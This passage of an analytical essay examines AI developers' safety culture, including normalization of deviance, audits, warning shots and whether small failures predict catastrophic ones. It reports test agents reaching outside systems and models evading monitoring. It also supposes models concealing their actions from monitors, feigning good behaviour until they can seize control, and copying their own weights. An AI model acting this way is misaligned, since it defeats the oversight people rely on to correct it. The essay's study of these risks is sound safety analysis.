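| Testing models for dangerous abilities | Proactive | Developers measured hacking skill before any model was known to have caused a disaster with it |
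| Keeping those tests contained | Reactive until mid-2026, now calculative | OpenAI and Anthropic restricted internet access and extended monitoring after agents had reached outside systems |
| Acting on internal warnings | Reactive | What OpenAI's team saw in May did not prompt an adequate response until after the breach in July |
| Searching for past failures | Reactive, becoming proactive | Both companies searched their records widely, but only after the first incidents |
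| Telling the public | Reactive to calculative | OpenAI now has deadlines, while Google disclosed its case after a newspaper asked |
| Stopping work over safety concerns | Proactive in places | OpenAI delayed a model in September because of its researchers' concerns |
| Allowing outside review | Calculative | METR has examined both companies, but by agreement with them |

The placement for testing is the most generous. The tests were a deliberate search for hazards, like a HAZOP (hazard and operability study), but several of them caused the harm they were meant to anticipate. The testers deserve credit for looking for hazards, but also blame for running those tests without adequate containment.

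OpenAI's handling of the wiki incident could belong on a lower rung than the table gives it. If the company's leaders knew about the incident for weeks and intended to say nothing, they were hiding unwelcome information, which is pathological in Westrum's sense. If they were still investigating, they were only slow to disclose it. OpenAI published its disclosure framework less than two weeks after outsiders exposed the case, so outside pressure probably explains the timing.

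OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence of a more mature culture. Ortutay reports that on 28 September the company postponed the model's release after its researchers raised concerns about unauthorized behavior. The model was better at completing tasks than earlier ones, so the delay gave up some commercial advantage, and it came before the model was known to have done any serious damage. However, the company was already under heavy scrutiny for what other models had done.

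It is harder to judge whether staff feel safe raising such concerns. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers AI safety and treats retaliation as misconduct, but a written policy is evidence of a calculative safety culture at most. How many concerns employees raise and how managers respond would be better evidence.

The table draws mostly on OpenAI and Anthropic because they have published the most about their failures. This doesn't mean they are more dangerous than Meta, Google or companies that have published nothing. Reports can increase while serious events become rarer, as happened at British Airways. A company that searches 481 million records will find incidents that a competitor would miss by searching less thoroughly.

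## Whether AI developers can build a safety culture without a disaster

By late 2026 the leading AI developers were searching for their own failures and publishing some of them, mostly in response to incidents that had killed nobody. People who study the industry disagree about whether these practices will grow into a mature safety culture. Some expect competition to weaken the practices until there is a disaster. Others think developers can learn what they need from failures that do little harm. Still others doubt that methods developed for refineries and aircraft suit AI at all.

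### Competition and drift

AI development lacks several things that help sustain safety cultures in other fields. A pilot who ignores a hazard may die in the crash, and a nurse sees the patient she has harmed. Most AI developers never meet the people their models affect, and the failures they fear most would be rare and have not happened yet. Airlines and hospitals use checklists and drills to maintain good habits, but these are hard to design for accidents that nobody can yet describe. AI researchers also disagree about which risks matter. Many of their norms come from universities, where few people expect their research to hurt anyone, and from startups, which prize speed.

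These are handicaps, but other fields have overcome some of them. The biologists at Asilomar agreed on precautions even though they disagreed about the danger. Living close to the danger doesn't guarantee safety, since du Pont's mills kept exploding beside his house. The accident at Three Mile Island led to safety reforms without killing anyone, which counts against the view of some pessimists that a safety mindset always follows loss of life.

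Competition is a more serious problem. If a company pauses its research, the people it most needs can leave and do the same work for a competitor, while those who stay may fear for their jobs. Managers can tell staff that speed and safety both come first, but a late launch is much easier to notice than a skipped precaution. Culture also changes slowly, while AI developers replace their best models several times a year. Genesis Health System, which runs hospitals in Iowa, says it needed about eight years to bring down its rate of serious safety events.

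Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies could complete every safety procedure and still drift toward catastrophe. They studied the *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and 737 MAX accidents and identified four conditions that lead organizations to accept growing risks:

- production pressure, under which people who urge caution have to prove that something is dangerous, although the people who want to go ahead should have to prove that it is safe
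- false assurance, in which people take earlier successes as evidence of safety
- structural secrecy, in which the ordinary division of work keeps a warning from the people who could act on it
- weakened oversight, as when Boeing's own employees did much of the 737 MAX's certification work on the regulator's behalf

Suppose a company tests each new model for attempts to evade monitoring. One model tries in 1 test out of 1,000. Reviewers study the attempts, find that they did no harm and approve the release. The next model tries in 1 test out of 500, and the reviewers approve it too, because the last release went well. If the rate doubles with each of the next five models, it reaches about 1 in 16, even though the company has followed its procedures every time and no reviewer has accepted more than a doubling.

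The evidence that AI companies are drifting away from safe practices is weaker than the explanation of how they could. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases can't show how often drift ends in disaster, because they chose organizations whose disasters investigators had documented thoroughly. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in every industry it examined, including aviation and nuclear power. But if drift is that common, it must also occur in many organizations that never have a disaster.

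Several safety researchers have left AI companies and complained that the companies put products ahead of safety, and the companies have repeatedly revised their safety policies. Barkett and colleagues concede that this record could reflect either drift or learning, and suggest looking at what prompts each revision. Companies that change their policies after new safety findings are probably learning, while those that loosen them after a competitor's release are probably drifting. OpenAI's tighter monitoring after the Hugging Face intrusion looks like learning by this test, although a single change made under heavy public scrutiny is weak evidence.

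AI companies are more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing were, and some warn the public about them. Awareness may not be enough, though. NASA's managers knew how the agency had lost *Challenger*, but they still came to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem.

Barkett and colleagues want safety staff to be able to stop a release without being overruled by the managers responsible for shipping it. They also want managers to answer safety objections in writing. If a company releases a model in stages, they want the company to produce evidence of safety before each expansion. Many staged releases instead expand unless someone finds a problem.

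Large software companies already limit themselves with error budgets, which Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) examine in *Unsafe at any AUC*. Once a service has failed too often, the budget requires its team to stop launching features. Google's handbook says this takes the politics out of disputes between developers and operators. Kroll and colleagues think it only moves the politics to an earlier stage, when leaders commit themselves to reliability. Leaders can often still override the budget, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a review afterward. Competition for staff can also help safety, because leading researchers can choose their employers, and some leave companies they think don't take safety seriously.

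The same example shows how much precautions depend on self-interest. Outages drive away customers, so a company's leaders have a business reason to limit them. If a precaution would cost a company more than it could expect to gain, Kroll and colleagues think the pressure to take it has to come from outside, for example from regulators.

### Learning from failures that do little harm

Optimists can point out that AI developers have better records of their failures than almost any earlier field had. Jeffrey Cooper had to rely on anesthesiologists' memories, but a developer can store every step an agent takes. After a small accident, the developer can also run the same model hundreds of times in the same situation, changing one condition at a time to test what caused it. Cooper could not repeat an operation to see whether a differently shaped knob would have prevented a mistake.

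Public records are also useful. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann used reports from the public AI Incident Database to identify six ways deployed AI systems cause harm. Such records include only what someone noticed and chose to report, so they are better for learning how harm happens than how often.

But a company might not search its own records, and outsiders cannot check what it says about them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts use confidential information to verify developers' safety claims, much as accountants check a company's finances. The auditors would interview staff, read records of decisions and examine models the company uses only internally.

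Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. The second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, relies less on the company's word and considers the whole organization. The top two are not yet feasible, and only at the fourth could auditors rule out serious deception by the company. An audit of a fast-changing AI system can go out of date within days or weeks, so Brundage and colleagues want findings to expire when their assumptions stop being true. Auditors would review slow-changing things, such as safety culture, only periodically.

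Such audits would address secrecy and weak oversight. They would be less useful if companies could shop for lenient auditors, so Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and a body to supervise the auditors. The group's greatest worry about audit quality is that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise.

Safety culture is especially easy to judge by the wrong evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies on their published safety policies. It gave one company 75 percent for having a strong risk culture because its policy described embedding risk-aware practices in the daily work of its staff. The Soviet nuclear industry's regulations would have scored well on a similar test, even though the industry's safety culture was poor. An auditor with access to records could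 instead choose 20 past warnings at random and find out who raised each one, who heard about it, and whether anyone stopped work.

Kroll and colleagues also recommend the premortem, in which team members imagine that their project has already failed and explain why. Because the exercise asks for doubts, team members can raise ones that would sound disloyal in an ordinary meeting. Like a HAZOP, a premortem requires no accident and can help staff identify which near misses to look for. But Kroll and colleagues warn that such an exercise can itself become a hazard if managers believe it has solved the problem of safety.

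### Whether older industries' methods suit AI

Engineers usually estimate risks from long experience with similar equipment, and nobody has such experience with AI that is smarter than people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of such systems, published an essay on this problem by a former ExxonMobil risk assessor. The essay, *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, explains that oil companies place each hazard on a grid by its probability and consequences. The highest single risk that a well-run refinery routinely accepts is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death a year.

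In a 2023 survey, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton decided he would rather not build the atomic bomb if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was more than 3 in a million. Five percent is almost 17,000 times that limit. The essay concludes that a mature industry facing such a risk would stop work immediately.

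The comparison has limits, some of which are acknowledged in the essay. The survey covered the whole field, whereas a refinery's figure covers one hazard in one year. The experts gave opinions, while Compton's colleagues could calculate the physics. The essay's author thinks traditional methods mostly fail for the long-term effects of superhuman AI. The grid can therefore show that the risks experts fear are far above what other industries accept, but not that those fears are accurate.

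A related objection is that people can learn from a failure only if they can find its cause. In January 1967, a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts. NASA's engineers traced it to probable causes, including damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, and redesigned the spacecraft. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues for halting superintelligence research, contrasts this with AI, where developers typically retrain a misbehaving model until the behavior becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it.

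This seriously limits what developers can learn about their models, but some causes of AI failures are outside the model. Cooper's group found ways to prevent deaths by studying hoses, knobs and tired people. OpenAI could find out why an early warning had not reached the right staff even if it didn't fully understand why its agents cheated.

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI is not so new that engineers must reinvent safety for it. They say that safety depends on the whole system of people, software, incentives and rules, and that no one can install a safety culture like a component. Their main example is site reliability engineering, which shows that an organization can manage software too complex for any one person to understand. But they acknowledge that this practice tolerates failures that a safety engineer would try to rule out.

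High-reliability organizations may also be the wrong model because an aircraft carrier's crew, for example, runs much the same equipment for years, whereas an AI developer keeps building something new. Companies that design computer chips or self-driving cars are closer to AI developers. Many of them have a separate team, often larger than the design team, whose job is to find as many important faults as possible. A careful self-driving car company starts operating in a few places and in good weather, and expands as evidence accumulates. Chip designers have a great advantage over AI developers, though, because they can check a chip against an exact description of what it should do, and nobody has such a description for a general-purpose AI model.

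Some methods depend less on a long record. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) recommends the safety case, which the British nuclear industry introduced formally in 1965 and fields from healthcare to high-rise building have since adopted. In a safety case, developers have to argue from current evidence that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. If they don't understand the system well enough, the gap should show in their argument. AI Now Institute (2025), in a critique of military AI, complains that AI developers have borrowed terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" (attacking a system to find its faults) but changed their meanings so much that little of the original rigor remains. This is a good reason to insist on the original standards rather than abandon the method.

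Habits may transfer to AI development more easily than procedures. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) applies to AI research the preoccupation with failure typical of high-reliability organizations. Comparing AI with another field can be useful even where a method does not transfer. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and observed that finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI is a lesson in itself. Aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours does not transfer directly either, because nobody can calculate such a figure for a language model, but developers can still demand more evidence for the uses that could do more harm.

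### Whether a survivable disaster would bring reform

People who work on AI policy often speak of warning shots, events alarming enough to make people act before something worse happens. Some business leaders have said that stricter rules would require more evidence of danger. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that much more significant action would require "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger", according to *Preparing for a warning shot*.

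History offers some encouragement, because institutions have sometimes changed without a disaster. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* cites Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, which changed American institutions. Sputnik harmed nobody, but it made Americans want to move faster, and a demonstration of another country's powerful AI could have the same effect. *What Will Be AI's Challenger Disaster?* (2025) cites Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which helped lead Congress to create a road safety agency. People had been dying in cars for decades, and Nader persuaded the public to hold manufacturers partly responsible. Like the ABC broadcast on anesthesia, his book had its effect without a new disaster.

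*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026) lists what an event would need to bring about effective action. The event would have to come early enough and be sudden, vivid and unexpected. People would have to blame AI and turn against its further development, and someone would need a workable policy ready.

A pandemic that someone started with AI's help would be vivid, but investigators might never prove that AI had been involved. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from. People might also want more AI to develop vaccines. A cyberattack on essential services would be easier to connect with AI. A 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline led to fuel shortages and panic buying in the southeastern United States, although the attackers never reached the pipeline's controls. But a 2015 attack that cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours made little impression abroad.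 People may also get used to attacks that worsen gradually, and may respond by buying AI tools for defense.

The post calls for a halt to the development of more capable general AI, and it judges warnings by whether they would lead to action against superintelligence. By that standard, a warning would fail even if every developer responded by containing tests properly and reporting near misses, though that response would be a success for the growth of a safety culture. Warnings may therefore be more likely to improve safety practices than to stop the technology.

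Even an enormous disaster may change little. COVID-19 caused 15 million to 35 million extra deaths, yet governments have done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic. If Anyone Builds It notes that, as of August 2025, research that makes viruses more dangerous continued around the world, largely unrestricted. It also described the response to earlier signs of AI misbehavior as a collective shrug. The response to the 2026 incidents was stronger. Developers paused some work and regulators issued guidance, so small failures can have more influence than that description implied.

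*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that a disaster is a warning only to people who already have some idea of what it would mean. A comment on the post gives the example of Microsoft's chatbot Sydney. Developers patched over its misbehavior without fixing the cause, and people came to find the misbehavior funny.

If people act only after accidents, preventing small ones could leave them complacent about large ones. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne) suggests that it might be better to let some accidents happen and use them to win support for a ban on dangerous AI research. *Automation and Its Discontents* (Sterri and Skjelbred) replies that it is doubtful whether anyone may allow serious harm for a ban that might never come or might prove unnecessary. The plan also needs an accident of the right size. Companies could dismiss a small one as a fixable glitch,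 while a very large one could leave nobody able to respond. And people who had done nothing to prevent an accident would not be credible when they used it to argue for safety.

A field that deliberately allowed small accidents would lose some of the practice it needed, because investigating and preventing them is a way to learn. Any reform might also fade, as the extra care after a death did in Madsen's coal mines.

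### Whether the worst failure would come with a warning

If a model understood that trying to take control from people too early would lead its developers to retrain it or shut it down, it might behave well until it was strong enough to take control permanently. Sterri and Skjelbred consider this the biggest problem with relying on accidents. Danger also need not grow in proportion to ability. If Anyone Builds It points out that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet.

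Developers also have reason to expect some warning. If many AI systems of differing ability might try to escape control, the first to try will tend to be those that most overestimate their chances. Their attempts will probably fail, and people may notice. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests that catching a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a place outside its developer's control would be an adequate warning. The post notes that this could come too late.

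Waiting for a disaster to prompt reform can be a bad plan even if a survivable one is likely to come first. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that a survivable AI disaster would come before an unsurvivable one, and a 50 percent chance that people would respond to it well enough. A field that waited for the disaster would have only a 40 percent chance of reforming in time.

The philosopher Huw Price argued in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the greater the possible damage, the less probable it has to be before people should take it seriously. He noted that people cannot rely on trial and error to learn about a new kind of risk.

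Price's comparisons show how much the size of the damage matters. NASA's engineers put the risk of losing a space shuttle at about 1 in 100 launches. With a crew of seven, that is an expected loss of 0.07 lives per launch. Price estimated that commercial aviation has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, and suggested that figure as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk of an AI catastrophe that threatened the species. With 8 billion people at risk, a 1 in 10 million chance of killing everyone is an expected loss of 800 lives. Matching the shuttle's expected loss would require lowering that chance to about 1 in 110 billion.

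One objection to this rule is that anyone could demand attention by inventing a large enough catastrophe. Price's partial answer is to listen to people with relevant expertise, and some leading AI scientists are worried. The rule also requires only that people take a risk seriously, which might mean studying it or taking modest precautions without stopping work. The biologists of 1974 did roughly what Price recommends when they took precautions against a danger they could not estimate.

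### Whether small failures share causes with catastrophic ones

Near-miss reports can help prevent a catastrophe only if the near misses and the catastrophe have common causes. The blown fuses on the Therac-20 shared a cause with the fatal Therac-25 overdoses in Tyler, whereas falls and explosions at BP's refineries mostly had different causes.

*Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* argues that most of the risk of an AI catastrophe comes from the conditions in which people develop AI, such as companies racing each other and teams finding excuses to cut corners. It notes that even stories in which a hostile AI destroys humanity usually include people doing these things. If this is right, the worst failures would share many causes with small failures that have already happened.

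Other causes may not show up in small failures. Engineers distinguish an evident failure, such as a flat tire on a moving car, from a hidden one, such as a flat spare. MIRI's essay warns that AI developers can turn evident failures into hidden ones. Training a model until it passes a test for deception may make it more honest, or better at recognizing the test and deceiving its developers.

Suppose a model conceals what it is doing in 200 test runs, clumsily in half of them and skillfully in the rest. If monitors catch 90 of the clumsy attempts and 10 of the skillful ones, staff will mostly study clumsy attempts, while 90% of the attempts they miss will be skillful. They could correct every problem they saw and still know little about skillful concealment, which is more dangerous.

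People can also become worse at catching mistakes without anything going visibly wrong. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes how people come to rely on an AI system more than its reliability warrants because it is usually right. An employee who has approved 500 good recommendations in a row may stop reading them. There is no incident to report, so the company may discover this only when the system makes a serious mistake. The paper proposes a framework but does not measure how common the problem is.

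AI developers can judge what to learn from a small failure by asking whether its cause would still matter if the model were much more capable.

| Cause of a small failure | With a much more capable model | How well incident reports reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff leave a test connected to the internet by mistake | The same opening lets the model do more harm | Well, once someone notices |
| A warning does not reach anyone who can stop the work | There may be less time to correct the mistake | Well, if investigators can see internal messages |
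| The model misunderstands a simple instruction | This should become rarer | Well, because the mistake is usually obvious |
| The model conceals what it is doing | Concealment probably becomes harder to detect | Poorly, because reports include only the attempts that failed |
| People stop checking the model's work | They may check even less as it improves | Poorly, until a serious mistake gets through |

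Developers can partly measure what their monitors miss by planting problems for them to find. If staff secretly add 50 examples of concealed misbehavior to the records and the monitors find 40, the monitors miss about a fifth of such cases. The estimate applies only to the kinds of concealment the staff could imagine.
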